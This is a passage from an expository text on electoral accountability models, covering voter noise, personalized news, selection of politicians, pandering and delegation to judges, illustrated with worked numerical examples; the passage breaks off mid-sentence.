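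Aytimur and Bruns (2016), in *Accountability with large electorates*, show how far noise can weaken the incentive to serve voters. They use the career-concerns model but give each voter a private impression of the incumbent's performance, meaning his effort plus his ability. Each impression contains an independent error. The electorate is so large that these errors balance out exactly, so the voter in the middle has an accurate impression but doesn't know it is accurate.

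Suppose an incumbent performs 0.1 better than voters expected, and the error in each voter's impression has a standard deviation of 10. A single voter has a 50.4 percent chance of forming a favourable view. But if a million people vote, about 50.4 percent of them will favour the incumbent, and chance will almost never overturn a lead of that size.

Effort is therefore 0.40 in the first example, however vague the individual impressions are. Aytimur and Bruns explain that when impressions are vaguer, the incumbent's work changes each voter's opinion less, but opinions also lie closer to the dividing line, so a smaller change is enough to win a vote. These two effects exactly offset each other, so he works as hard as he would for a planner who saw his performance perfectly.

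This also works with a finite electorate. With errors of 10, a single voter would get effort of 0.04. The standard approximation for the median of a sample implies that about 100 voters would get 0.25 and 10,000 would get almost the full 0.40.

The same is true when the incumbent chooses between good and bad conduct. If σ is 10, a single voter deciding alone can make re-election only 4 percentage points more likely after good conduct than after bad. If 10,000 people with independent errors each vote by the midpoint standard, a good governor can expect 52 percent of the vote and a bad one 48 percent. With that many voters, the random variation in vote share is about half a percentage point, so the good governor is almost certain to win and the bad one almost certain to lose.

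A recession, by contrast, is a shared shock. It lowers everyone's impression at once, so the voter in the middle is as wrong as all the others. Suppose each impression contains a shared error of 3 and an individual error of 10. In a very large electorate, the individual errors cancel out and the shared one remains. Effort is then 0.13, as is D in the contract example, whether ten thousand people vote or a hundred million. The σ in both tables should therefore be read as shared noise.

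Aytimur and Bruns study one kind of shared error by adding a public signal, such as a press report that all voters read. Voters give the report weight because it is at least as accurate as their own impressions, so its mistakes affect them all. With individual errors of 10, a report with an error of 3 reduces effort from 0.40 to 0.14. A more accurate report, with an error of 1, reduces it only to 0.28. As private impressions become worthless, Aytimur and Bruns's formula turns into the career-concerns formula, with the error in the report as σnoise.

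In this model the incumbent works less when there is public news, even though the news leaves everyone better informed. Once some public news exists, making it more accurate increases his effort, but only a perfect report would restore it to 0.40. Aytimur and Bruns suggest that politicians may gain from vague publicity, such as photographs with new roads and fire trucks, because it adds a little public information that voters cannot avoid.

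The claim that ignorant voters can control an incumbent needs a long list of assumptions:

- Voters' errors are independent and average zero. People can share impressions with their friends as long as many separate groups remain, but mass media make the groups much larger.
- Everyone wants the same thing from the government, votes, and votes for the candidate he thinks abler.
- Voters correctly work out how much effort to expect. If they all expected one unit too much, the mistake would act like a shared error and effort would fall from 0.40 to 0.24.
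- Courts and legislatures already prevent serious abuses. Elections control only the freedom that remains, such as how the incumbent divides his time between public work and private ambitions.

The result also depends heavily on political balance. Aytimur and Bruns extend the model to voters who like or dislike the incumbent for reasons unrelated to performance. Effort stays at 0.40 if these preferences average zero, even if individual voters feel strongly. But if they favour the incumbent by an average of 0.03 (3 percent of the standard deviation of ability) and individual errors are 10, the formula in the 2016 paper gives effort of only about 0.004. Voters' impressions are so vague that even an excellent or terrible record changes their opinions by only a few hundredths, so this small advantage decides nearly every election in advance.

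Adding the press report with an error of 3 now raises effort from 0.004 to about 0.14, because it gives voters information strong enough to outweigh their loyalties. Aytimur and Bruns prove that public information always raises effort once the average advantage is large enough, and in this example the threshold is only about 0.015. When voters are as poorly informed as in this model, news therefore does harm only in a narrow range of cases.

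In the published version, Aytimur and Bruns (2019) add that overconfident voters can restore the full benefit of a large electorate. This makes sense if they trust their own impressions over the news, since the errors in those impressions cancel out across voters.

In *Electorates versus Voters*, Ashworth and Fowler (2020) argue more broadly that electorates should be judged separately from individual voters. They compare a single rational voter with a mixture of the fickle and partisan voters that survey research describes, and conclude that the mixture can still give politicians good incentives. Individual voters' ignorance therefore does not by itself show that elections discipline politicians weakly. However, the argument applies only to failings that differ between voters, and much of what retrospective voters judge, such as recessions, wars and inflation, affects nearly everyone at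 once.

Voters can remove some shared noise by comparing their state with its neighbours. If σ is 3 in the unemployment example and regional swings account for eight-ninths of the variance, comparing the state with many neighbours cuts σ to 1 and raises D from 0.13 to 0.38, so the governor refuses his friend's contract.

Averaging results over several years can help in a similar way if the noise in one year is unrelated to the noise in the next. Suppose each year's result contains noise of 3 and good conduct improves that result by 1. The average over four years then contains noise of 1.5, and D rises to 0.26. D takes nine years to reach 0.38. Longer terms would give voters more evidence at each election. But as Barro's model showed, they would also make the next election a more distant threat. Averaging fails when the disturbance is a slow drift that persists from year to year.

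### Voters who choose their own news

Voters partly choose what information they get about the government, increasingly through news feeds that adapt to their tastes. In *Electoral Accountability and Selection with Personalized Information Aggregation*, Li and Hu (2022) ask whether elections still discipline incumbents when each voter picks the signal that suits him best.

In the model, the incumbent knows whether his ability is high or low. Only a high-ability incumbent can exert effort, which he dislikes but which makes a good performance more likely. Voters form three groups, on the left, in the centre and on the right, and the two partisan groups mirror each other. Each group has a fixed limit on attention and cannot read the whole record, so it chooses a signal that amounts to a recommendation to keep or remove the incumbent.

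Centrists choose an unbiased news source, while partisans choose one that usually supports their party but occasionally reports strong evidence against it. A partisan could vote for his party without reading anything, so news is useful to him only if it sometimes changes his vote. Evidence strong enough to do that takes a lot of attention, and his attention is limited, so he can take it in only if it comes rarely.

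Li and Hu measure the quality of a signal by the difference between two probabilities: that it recommends keeping the incumbent after a good performance, and that it does so after a bad one. They call this its incentive power. If centrists make up less than half the electorate, the incentive power of the whole electorate is

power of a partisan's signal + (chance that partisans disagree × power of the centrists' signal)

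When the partisans agree they form a majority, and when they disagree the centrists decide.

In the paper's numerical example, the partisan signals have a power of 0.25, the centrists' signal has a power of 0.32, and partisans disagree 65 percent of the time. The electorate's power is therefore 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.32, or about 0.46. This is higher than any single group's power because the errors are independent and partly cancel, even with only three groups.

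Discipline ends abruptly in this model, as it did with the governor's contract. Let the value of office be 1. The incumbent makes an effort only if

(increase in the chance of good performance) × (incentive power of the electorate) ≥ cost of effort

If effort raises the chance of a good performance by 0.5 and has a disutility of 0.2, the electorate needs a power of at least 0.4 to induce effort. A power of 0.46 is enough, but centrists acting alone, with a power of 0.32, would get no effort.

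Even an electorate that passes the threshold may fail to discipline the incumbent. Li and Hu note that their model always has a second equilibrium in which nobody tries. If voters expect no effort, they can't learn about the incumbent's ability from the record, so they have no reason to read it, and the incumbent has no reason to work.

Discipline does not necessarily weaken when partisan voters become more extreme. Their own signals become less useful, but they also disagree more often, which leaves the decision to the centrists. The effect therefore depends on how much attention the centrists pay. Li and Hu's formulas give the following results when the partisans' attention is held at the level of the example.

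| Centrists' attention | Power with neutral partisans | Power with extreme partisans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Same as partisans | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Perfect | 0.77 | 1.00 |

In Li and Hu's model, giving partisans more balanced news has the same effect as making them less partisan. Li and Hu therefore warn that services such as AllSides, which present readers with opposing viewpoints, could make it harder to hold politicians to account. This warning applies mainly when centrists are well informed, and more balanced news would improve accountability if they were entirely inattentive.

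Li and Hu also find that linking voters' signals in the right way can increase the electorate's power without changing each group's accuracy. In the example, it rises from 0.46 to 0.91. These links spread the mistakes out so that they rarely produce a wrong majority. After a good performance, exactly two of the three groups receive the correct recommendation about 95 percent of the time. A shared shock does the reverse, because it makes the groups tend to err together. If the signals were aligned in that way, the centrists would decide every election and the electorate's power would be only 0.32. Li and Hu suggest that coordination between news aggregators could be good for voters, but aggregators that merely repeated each other's mistakes would align the signals instead.

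The model relies on symmetry, on two possible levels of performance, and on voters who support the candidate they prefer without considering whether their vote will matter. It also assumes that the record is accurate, even if voters read it carelessly. More attention from voters cannot help when performance depends mostly on luck. If effort raised the chance of a good performance by only 0.1 and still lowered an incumbent's utility by 0.2, he would not make the effort, even if every voter knew exactly how well he had performed.

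## Choosing better politicians from an unreliable record

Ferejohn's voters can credibly threaten to remove a failing governor because they expect any replacement to perform the same. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon 1999) examines what happens to that threat when politicians differ. Fearon calls a politician accountable to voters if people understand that the politician has a duty to act on voters' behalf, and if voters can reward or sanction him for how he does so. Voters who have this power may still be unwilling to use it.

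Suppose the governor in Ferejohn's example has a friend in the national treasury who sends the state grants worth 0.01 a term, whether or not the governor works. No challenger has such a friend. If the governor falls short of the standard, removing him can't undo his failure and would only lose voters the grants. Rational voters therefore keep him. He can foresee this, so he has no reason to work. If the challenger had the friend instead, voters would remove the governor however well he had done, and again he would not work.

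The threat to punish failure was credible because the candidates were equally good, so it stops being credible if they differ at all. Voters would gain if they could bind themselves to punish failure, since they would risk 0.01 a term to get an average of 0.26, but a large electorate cannot make such a promise. Some people may enjoy punishing a failed government and would carry out the threat for that reason. Fearon's critique applies to voters who only want the best government from now on.

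### When punishing and choosing coincide

In the treasury example, voters already know who is better and learn nothing more from the record. Besley replied in *Principled agents?* (2006) that results are usually evidence about what a politician is like. If good politicians are more likely to produce good results, a failure makes the incumbent a worse prospect than an unknown challenger. Voters who care only about the future then remove him, as they would if they wanted to punish him, so prospective and retrospective voting lead to the same choice.

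In the unemployment example, the standard that best selects politicians is also the one that gives the governor most reason to behave. Good conduct improved the figures by one percentage point on average, and the standard that gave him most reason to behave was the midpoint, 0.5. Suppose good politicians always govern well, at least some bad ones do not, and the challenger comes from the same pool as the incumbent. Any improvement above 0.5 is more likely under good conduct, so it makes the incumbent a better prospect than the challenger, and anything below 0.5 makes him a worse one. Voters who pick the better prospect therefore maximize D, the difference in re-election chances, without meaning to.

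They stop doing so if one candidate starts with an advantage. Suppose that before seeing any results, voters give the incumbent a 50 percent chance of being good and the challenger 60 percent, and that bad politicians always misbehave. The incumbent then needs good enough results to close the gap. If σ is 1, he needs an improvement of 0.9 points, and good conduct raises his chance of re-election by 0.36, compared with 0.38 when the candidates start level. If σ is 3, he needs 4.1 points, and good conduct raises his chance by only 0.06, compared with 0.13. If σ is 10, he needs 41 points, which is practically impossible, so he has no reason to behave.

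Besley's reply therefore works well when the record is clear or the candidates look much alike, but Fearon's critique still mostly applies when the record is noisy and voters already prefer one candidate.

### Besley's two kinds of politician

Besley calls politicians *congruent* if they share voters' interests and *dissonant* if they do not. Let π be the share of congruent politicians in the pool from which both incumbents and challengers come. *Political Economics*, Nannicini's lecture slides on Besley's book, gives the two-period version of the model.

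1. The incumbent privately learns whether the economy is in boom or recession, which determines the right policy. If he is dissonant, he also learns his rent, r, which is what he would gain privately from the wrong policy.
2. He chooses a policy. Voters benefit only if it is the right one.
3. Voters see whether they benefited, and either keep him or replace him with another politician from the pool.
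4. The winner serves one last term, with new economic conditions and a new rent.

A congruent politician always chooses the right policy. A dissonant one always takes the rent in the last term, when he has no election to win. In the first term he compares the rent with what he would lose by being out of office. If μ is the average rent, E the value of office itself and β the discount factor, another term is worth β(μ + E) to him now. He behaves well if

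r ≤ β(μ + E)

This is the earlier inequality with r in place of the temptation b, and β(μ + E) in place of B, the value of re-election. Voters see the result perfectly, so good conduct raises the incumbent's chance of winning from 0 to 1.

Now suppose we add to the model that voters learn the result before the election only with probability q, which depends on things like whether newspapers report what the incumbent did. Besley's lecture *Paying Politicians* uses the same r, μ, E and β, but there q is the chance that a dissonant politician is able to do what voters want. Besley, Burgess and Pratt (2002), in *Mass media and political accountability*, note that mass media can help citizens monitor incumbents and vote accordingly, but that economists had done little work on how well the media do this. In Besley and Prat's *Handcuffs for the grabbing hand*, governments can capture the media,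 which would lower q.

When voters learn nothing, the incumbent and the challenger look equally promising, so suppose they keep the incumbent. He is then certain to win if he behaves well, and wins with probability 1 − q if he does not. Good conduct raises his chance by q, and a dissonant politician behaves well if

r < qβ(μ + E)

### How better information can hide bad politicians

Let rents be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, with μ = E = 1 and β = 0.9. A dissonant incumbent behaves well if his rent is below 1.8q, which happens with probability 0.9q. Voters remove him if he misbehaves and they find out, which happens with probability

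q(1 − 0.9q)

The table shows what follows as voters become better informed. The last column assumes that half the pool is congruent.

| q | Dissonant incumbents who behave well | Dissonant incumbents removed | Chance that an incumbent known to have done well is congruent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10% | 10% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 19% | 82% |
| 0.56 | 50% | 28% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 24% | 60% |
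| 1 | 90% | 10% | 53% |

Conduct improves steadily down the table because a dissonant incumbent who misbehaves becomes more likely to lose. Removals of dissonant incumbents rise at first, peak at 28 percent when q is about 0.56, and then fall. Voters who always learn the result remove no more dissonant incumbents than voters who learn it one time in nine. Better-informed voters catch a larger share of the politicians who misbehave, but fewer misbehave, and voters cannot identify a dissonant politician who acts like a congruent one.

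A good result also becomes weaker evidence. When q is 0.11, voters who hear of a good result can be fairly sure that the incumbent shares their interests. When q is 1, a good result raises their estimate of that chance only from 50 to 53 percent, because nearly all politicians produce good results. The dissonant politicians who kept their jobs by producing good results all take their rents in the next term. How much that matters depends on how voters weigh better conduct now against worse politicians later.

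Even at its best, selection in this example raises the share of congruent politicians in the second term only from 50 to 57 percent. Voters replace just 28 percent of dissonant incumbents, and half of the new politicians are also dissonant. The gain is the same if uninformed voters toss a coin instead of keeping the incumbent, because they then remove congruent and dissonant politicians equally often.

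The peak depends on how much rents vary. If every rent were 1, no dissonant incumbent would behave until q reached about 0.56, so removals would rise with q up to that point. Above it, all dissonant incumbents would behave and voters would remove none. If every rent were 10, the average rent μ would also be 10, and another term would be worth only 9.9 to a dissonant incumbent. That is less than the rent of 10 he would give up by behaving, so no amount of information would make him behave, and removals would keep rising with q.

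For the same reason, low turnover is hard to interpret. In Nannicini's version, where voters always learn the result, the chance that an incumbent loses is (1 − π)(1 − λ), where λ is the share of dissonant incumbents who behave well. If half of politicians are congruent and λ is 0.9, only 5 percent of incumbents lose. The figure would also be 5 percent if 95 percent of politicians were congruent and the rest never behaved well. Voters are safe in a politician's last term only in the second case.

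Raising politicians' pay has the same two effects as raising q. In *Paying Politicians*, higher pay (E) leads more dissonant incumbents to behave well, which makes good conduct less informative about an incumbent's type.

### Why voters may prefer a newcomer

In the two-period model, the winner of the election is always in his last term, so voters only need to judge which candidate is more likely to be congruent. *Paying Politicians* complicates this choice by assuming that elections continue indefinitely but each politician can serve at most two terms. A newcomer who wins can therefore run again, while a re-elected incumbent cannot.

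Besley finds that voters should re-elect a successful incumbent only if he is at least as likely to choose the right policy as a newcomer. Suppose half the pool of politicians is congruent and 20 percent of dissonant newcomers choose the right policy. A successful incumbent will choose it again with probability 0.83, compared with 0.60 for a newcomer, so voters keep the incumbent. Second-term politicians do better as a group than first-term ones, even though the dissonant politicians among them no longer choose the right policy.

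If 90 percent of dissonant newcomers behaved well, as in the last row of the table, the incumbent would have a 0.53 probability of behaving well next term and the newcomer 0.95, so voters would prefer the newcomer. But then incumbents could not expect a reward for good conduct, and dissonant ones would have no reason to behave well. In this example, voters can keep re-electing successful incumbents only if no more than about 41 percent of dissonant newcomers behave well. Besley keeps the share low enough by assuming that some dissonant politicians cannot do what voters want.

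This is a version of Ferejohn's objection to Barro, that voters will not re-elect someone who is about to stop trying. Kartik and Van Weelden (2018), in *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage*, find the same pattern more generally. Incumbents are at a disadvantage when politicians behave better to build a reputation and newcomers need one more, but they have the advantage when concern for reputation makes conduct worse.

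### Voters who can keep searching

*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models politicians who serve until voters replace them from an endless supply of candidates. Some politicians are good and work in every term. The rest are opportunists, who value each term in office at 1 but lose part of that, κ, if they work.

Each term produces a signal, such as a pass or a fail, that depends partly on whether the incumbent worked but never proves that he shirked. Voters look at his whole record and either keep him or accept a small loss to replace him, and a politician they remove never returns. Voters choose whoever they expect to work harder next term. They never punish anyone for the sake of it, so Fearon's critique does not count against the model.

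Opportunists will work in every term only if the threat of removal is strong enough. Let p be the chance that the signal is right, so an incumbent who works passes with probability p and one who shirks passes with probability 1 − p. The strictest rule removes him after any fail. If he always works, he keeps his job each term with probability p, and his career is worth

(1 − κ)/(1 − δp)

where δ is his discount factor. Working raises his chance of keeping this career by 2p − 1. He therefore works only if

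δ(2p − 1)(1 − κ)/(1 − δp) ≥ κ

which rearranges to the condition that Kartik and colleagues give for a signal of this kind. Suppose κ is 0.3, δ is 0.9 and the signal is whether the improvement in unemployment passed the midpoint. When σ is 1, the signal is right 69 percent of the time, so working is worth 0.64 to an opportunist and costs him 0.3. Full discipline is possible. When σ is 3, the signal is right only 57 percent of the time and working is worth 0.17, so it is not. The dividing line is at σ of about 1.8.

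The main theorem of Kartik and colleagues implies that voters are guaranteed a good outcome in the long run only where they cannot fully discipline politicians. If full discipline is impossible, every equilibrium (a combination of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own) eventually reaches a point after which the incumbent works in every term. If full discipline is possible, every incumbent always works in one equilibrium, but in another, opportunists keep returning to office and shirking.

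When noise prevents elections from keeping opportunists working all the time, voters eventually remove every opportunist. Over a long enough record, voters either find out that a politician is an opportunist or he keeps working just as a good politician would. If they find him out and expect him to shirk, they prefer a newcomer, who might be good. If he keeps working, he does so only because poor results could lose him his job, so a run of bad luck will eventually remove him.

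Good politicians, by contrast, have some chance of staying in office forever. Voters will not replace an incumbent who they are almost certain is good, because some newcomers shirk. A good incumbent's reputation can rise to that level because opportunists do not work reliably enough to match his record. It may then never fall far enough for him to risk being replaced. Not every good politician will stay permanently, but voters keep trying new politicians until a good one does.

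The result holds even when newcomers are unattractive to voters. Kartik and colleagues show that new opportunists almost always shirk if full discipline is impossible, good candidates are scarce and incumbents are easy to replace. Voters are reluctant to take a chance on a newcomer, but an opportunist's record eventually becomes so bad that they do.

Where full discipline is possible, the bad equilibrium depends on what voters expect. In the equilibrium that Kartik and colleagues construct, a new opportunist works some of the time. If he passes in his first term, he works until his first fail. Voters then remove him, as they would a good politician with the same record. The fail isn't evidence that the incumbent is an opportunist, since opportunists were also working at that stage, and voters still think he is more likely to be good than a newcomer is. But they expect him to shirk from then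 on if he is an opportunist, so they prefer the newcomer. Every incumbent eventually loses office this way, and new opportunists who shirk some of the time keep arriving.

Kartik and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium where politicians' effort doesn't last, voters must sometimes remove politicians with above-average reputations. They describe this as a trap of excessive turnover that arises from political norms. Voters in two countries with identical institutions and equally accurate information could therefore get very different governments, depending on what they expect of a politician after a setback.

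### How long the search takes

Voters eventually find a good politician if the signal is informative at all, but the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, and it can take very long. If σ is 10 in the unemployment example, the signal is right 52 percent of the time. In one equilibrium for that case, opportunists never work and voters keep an incumbent as long as he has at least as many passes as fails.

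The following figures come from a standard random-walk calculation, which Kartik and colleagues do not make. A good politician has about an 8 percent chance of never falling behind. Unsuccessful incumbents last an average of 25 terms, although about half lose office after one, because a few build a long lead through early luck. If half the pool is good, voters go through an average of 25 unsuccessful politicians before they find one they will keep, which takes about 630 terms, or 2,500 years if each term lasts four years. Until then, the incumbent works in slightly fewer than half of all terms, so voters do no better than if they had picked each politician at random and kept him for life.

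The wait is much shorter when there is less noise. If σ is 3, and κ is 0.7 so that opportunists still never work, the wait averages 57 terms, or about 230 years. It could be shorter in other equilibria, especially if opportunists work some of the time. But in both examples, a normal political career is too short for voters to become sure of a politician from his record.

Politicians also retire and die. Kartik and colleagues find that if these departures are random and full discipline is impossible, no equilibrium settles permanently on effort, because voters must search again whenever a good politician leaves. Voters can still spend nearly all their time under good politicians if departures are rare enough. In the example with σ at 3, that would require careers much longer than 57 terms.

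Term limits prevent voters from keeping a good politician. A change in the politician's character would too, but politicians in the model are either good or opportunistic for life. A long record is less useful if politicians who start out honest become corrupt in office.

### Where good candidates come from

Voters can select a good politician only if some stand for office. Kartik and colleagues find that if every candidate is an opportunist, there is always an equilibrium in which all of them shirk. Good candidates also have to keep standing. In the example with σ at 10, cutting their share from 50 to 10 percent lengthens the average wait from 630 terms to more than 3,200.

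The guarantee still holds if some politicians are bad and never work, because voters eventually remove them too. It also holds if good politicians sometimes make no effort, although voters then get less from the one they keep.

Kartik and colleagues treat the share of good candidates as fixed, but office may appeal more to bad candidates than to good ones. In *Paying Politicians*, a congruent citizen stands for office only if E is at least as much as he earns outside politics. A dissonant citizen also expects rents, so with E = μ = 1 he might give up an outside income of as much as 2. If congruent and dissonant citizens are equally common and have the same range of outside incomes, as few as a third of the candidates could be congruent. Raising E to 3 would increase that minimum to 43 percent, because rents would then be a smaller part of what a dissonant citizen gains from office.

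This gives Besley an argument for higher pay that does not depend on discipline. He quotes V. O. Key's remark that people who can choose only among rascals are "certain to choose a rascal". The calculation is crude, as Besley admits, because it assumes the winner is drawn at random from everyone willing to serve and leaves out campaigns and how parties select candidates.

### Whether voters can still replace those who govern

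The theorem applies only if voters lose little from the act of replacing an incumbent. That loss, as a fraction of what voters gain from a term of effort, must be smaller than the share of good politicians in the pool. If one candidate in ten is good, the loss must be less than a tenth of the gain. Kartik and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 model by Roger Myerson, in which voters can lose so much from replacing incumbents that they keep opportunists who always shirk.

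It also matters who has power, because voters can remove a governor but not the officials who carry out his decisions. *The Unelected Hand?* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024) adds a bureaucrat to a two-period model like Besley's. The bureaucrat and the politician each propose a policy, and if they disagree, the bureaucrat's proposal wins with a fixed probability. Voters see only the policy the government adopts.

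Suppose the bureaucrat wins 40 percent of disagreements. For any given proposal from the bureaucrat, the politician's choice then changes the chance of a policy being adopted by only 60 percentage points. However voters respond to the policy, his choice can't change his chance of re-election by more than that. They may remove a good politician for a policy he opposed, or keep a bad one because an honest bureaucrat overruled him.

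Lodato and colleagues find that some bureaucratic influence can still be good for voters. Without it, a good politician may choose a policy he knows is wrong because it will make him look honest. When bureaucrats influence the policy, he has less control over it and therefore over his reputation, so he may as well propose the right one. In some cases an intermediate amount of influence is best because it removes this temptation without giving too much power to officials who may themselves be corrupt.

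A voter who has found a good politician would still have a bad bureaucrat in office. In the example, the bureaucrat would overrule the politician in 40 percent of their disagreements, and no election could change that. Voters gain less from choosing well when people or institutions they cannot replace make a larger share of the decisions.

Kartik and colleagues also assume that each newcomer takes over the same office, under the same rules, whatever his predecessor did. A bad incumbent can waste his term but cannot cancel the next election, make himself harder to remove or do irreversible harm. Hundreds of terms of trial and error are tolerable only because none of the voters' mistakes is permanent.

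## When clearer information makes government worse

Voters may need hundreds of terms to find a good politician from a noisy record. More information could shorten that search, but politicians adapt to what voters can see. In Besley's example, better information improved politicians' conduct but made dissonant politicians harder to identify. Better information can also make conduct worse, depending on what voters learn.

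### Voters who see the policy as well as the result

*Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita 2014) compares voters who know only their own welfare, as in Fiorina's theory, with voters who also see which policy the government chose.

Policies in their model lie on a line, with the voters' ideal at 0. Moderate politicians always choose 0. Suppose a right-wing extremist prefers 1 and a left-wing extremist prefers −1. The incumbent comes from the right and the challenger from the left, and each is a moderate with probability π. Voters lose the square of the distance between the policy and 0, plus or minus noise with a standard deviation of 1. An extremist loses the square of the distance between the policy and his own ideal, whether or not he is in office. Everyone weights the first term by 1 − δ and the second by δ. No election follows the second term, so the winner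 then chooses the policy he prefers.

Voters therefore want a moderate in the second term. If they can see the policy, any choice other than 0 exposes the incumbent as an extremist. A small concession gains him nothing, so he chooses either 0 or 1. Choosing 0 costs him 1 − δ. Choosing 1 costs him the election, and the next policy will then be at a distance of 1 from his ideal if the challenger is a moderate, or 2 if the challenger is an extremist. He imitates a moderate if

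δ[π + 4(1 − π)] ≥ 1 − δ

which rearranges to δ ≥ 1/(5 − 3π). If half of politicians are moderates, the dividing line is at about 0.29.

Voters who see only their welfare re-elect the incumbent if it reaches a standard K, halfway between what they expect from a moderate and what they expect from an extremist. If they expect an extremist to choose a, then K = −a²/2. Each small step towards the centre now raises his chance of winning a little. He keeps moving until another step would cost him as much as it gains:

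(1 − δ)(1 − a) = δaφ(a²/2)[π + 4(1 − π)]

The solution always lies between 0 and 1 because the politician loses almost nothing by moving slightly away from his own ideal, while moving the last bit of the way to the voters' ideal would improve their welfare too little to win him many votes.

The table gives results calculated from these formulas when half of politicians are moderates.

| Weight on the second term, δ | What voters see | Extremist's first policy | Chance of a moderate in the second term | Voters' expected loss |
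|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Welfare only | 0.81 | 56% | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | Welfare and policy | 1 | 75% | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | Welfare only | 0.60 | 54% | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | Welfare and policy | 0 | 50% | 0.20 |

When δ is 0.2, voters who see the policy can remove every extremist. But extremists know this, so they give up on re-election and do what they want in the first term, which matters more to voters. When δ is 0.4, extremists imitate moderates completely. Voters can't tell the two apart, but first-term policy is good enough to leave voters better off.

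However, if extremists prefer 0.5 instead of 1 and make up only a fifth of politicians, voters gain from seeing the policy even when δ is 0.2. They lose 0.042 when they see it and 0.046 when they don't. When δ is very high, voters care mostly about who governs next, so full imitation hurts them. If extremists prefer 0.8, half of politicians are moderates and δ is 0.9, voters do better without seeing the policy, but only by about 0.0001. In these examples, the serious harm comes from extremists who give up.

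More information for voters can make government worse only because politicians adjust their policies to what voters can see. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita criticize researchers who judge democracy by testing what voters know. They warn that their models don't show that real voters would be better off knowing less than they do now. Researchers have to find out how governments behave when voters' information changes.

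The same article shows that removing luck from the record can hurt voters. Some voters blame politicians for visible events outside their control, such as natural disasters. This adds noise, but it can also push an extremist towards the centre. Suppose he prefers a policy of 2 and cares so little about the future that he stays close to it. Voters expect a welfare of −4 from him and require −2, so he needs luck of two standard deviations to win. If voters also blamed or credited him for random events that doubled the standard deviation, he would need only one. A small concession would then raise his chance of winning more than twice as much as before, even though D, measured here between his policy and a moderate's, would fall from 0.95 to 0.68. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita prove that voters can gain from this mistake under a narrow set of conditions, when extremists are far from them, moderates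 are rare and the future matters little.

### Effort that hides ability

Ashworth and colleagues (2017) find that harder work can make results less informative about a politician's ability, even if he does not know his own ability and so cannot be hiding it. This happens when effort and ability are *substitutes*, meaning that extra effort does more for a less able politician. Their example is monitoring officials, which matters most for a politician whom officials would otherwise ignore. Effort and ability are *complements* when extra effort does more for a more able politician. For example, hours spent designing an ambitious reform may achieve more for a politician whose officials will carry it out.

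Suppose half of governors get on well with their officials, and the noise in results has a standard deviation of 1. These governors achieve a result of about 10 with or without monitoring. The others achieve 0 without monitoring, 9 with close monitoring and almost 10 with constant monitoring. If all governors move from close to constant monitoring, the average first-term result rises by 0.5. But voters can no longer tell the two kinds apart, so the chance that the second-term governor gets on well with his officials falls from 60 to 50 percent. Because no governor monitors in his last term, the average second-term result drops from about 6 to 5. Over both terms, voters lose about 0.5.

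Voters still get 15 over the two terms, compared with 12.5 if nobody had monitored officials. The trade-off concerns only the last bit of effort. When effort and ability are complements, voters face no trade-off, because more effort both improves results and helps them choose better.

Ashworth and colleagues also show that voters may set a lower performance standard when politicians work harder, because the results are then less informative. A lenient standard is therefore poor evidence that politicians are making little effort.

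### Pandering

A politician *panders* by choosing the policy voters expect to be right despite having reason to think it wrong. In an influential 2001 model by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, politicians know more than voters about which policy is right, and some politicians know more than others. Voters want to keep the well-informed ones in office.

Suppose voters think there is a 70 percent chance that policy A is right and a 30 percent chance that policy B is. Half of incumbents always know which is right, and the others get advice that is correct 80 percent of the time. If they all follow their information, the well-informed choose A 70 percent of the time and the rest choose it 62 percent of the time. Voters who see an incumbent choose A should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that he is well informed from 50 to 53 percent, and those who see him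 choose B should lower it to 44 percent. If voters see only the choice, they keep incumbents who choose A. An incumbent whose advice favours B should think B has a 63 percent chance of being right, but he will choose A if he cares enough about staying in office.

An incumbent has less reason to choose a popular policy he thinks is wrong if voters might find out before the election whether it worked. In Devdariani's model (*Agency Problems in Political Science*, 2022), voters decide whether finding out is worth the effort, and they generally check more often after an unpopular policy. This can encourage politicians to be truthful, but a strong incumbent may choose the popular policy to avoid scrutiny, while a weak one may choose whichever policy draws more scrutiny because he needs a success.

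Devdariani also considers incumbents who foresee an outside shock, such as the fall in Georgia's currency that began in 2014, whose effects voters cannot separate from those of policy. An incumbent who expects a very large or very small shock does not pander. If he expects a moderately bad one, he may pander because he cannot win re-election otherwise. If he expects a moderately good one, he may pander to protect himself in case the policy he believes in fails. Voters do worse overall when incumbents can foresee the shock.

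### When to leave the decision to a judge

In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole ask when voters are better off leaving a decision to an official they cannot remove. They use "judge" to mean any such official, including an appointed bureaucrat.

An official makes one decision in each of two terms, and each right decision is worth 1 to voters. He knows which action is right. With probability π he is congruent, meaning that he prefers the right action, and otherwise he prefers the wrong one. Voters know only that the popular action is right with probability p > 1/2. A politician faces re-election between the terms, while a judge stays for both. An official gains b from taking the action he prefers and B from staying in office.

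Suppose first that voters never learn before the election whether the decision was right. If B is greater than b, every politician takes the popular action in the first term, whatever he knows. Voters therefore learn nothing about him from what he does, and the second term is no better than a random draw. Voters get p + π from a politician, 2π from a judge and 2p from a referendum each term. The politician's payoff lies between the other two, so he is never the best of the three. If B is less than b, he does as he prefers, and voters keep him only if he took the popular action. This gives them π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)].

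The table assumes that 70 percent of officials are congruent.

| Chance that the popular action is right | Referendum | Judge | Politician, B > b | Politician, B < b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.53 |

Judges are therefore best when the public is poorly informed and politicians are eager to stay in office. Maskin and Tirole add that a politician who intends to pander has little reason to study the question, since he needs only a poll. They conclude that technical decisions may be best left to judges or appointed officials. Politicians should make the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, because these raise b and so make pandering less attractive.

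Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne found that people filed more employment-discrimination charges in American states whose judges faced re-election. Maskin and Tirole cite this as a sign that elected judges pander more. The finding suggests that elections affect judges' behaviour, but more charges do not show that the judges made wrong decisions.

Now suppose voters learn with probability q, before the election, whether the first decision was right. Every politician can then be induced to take the right action if

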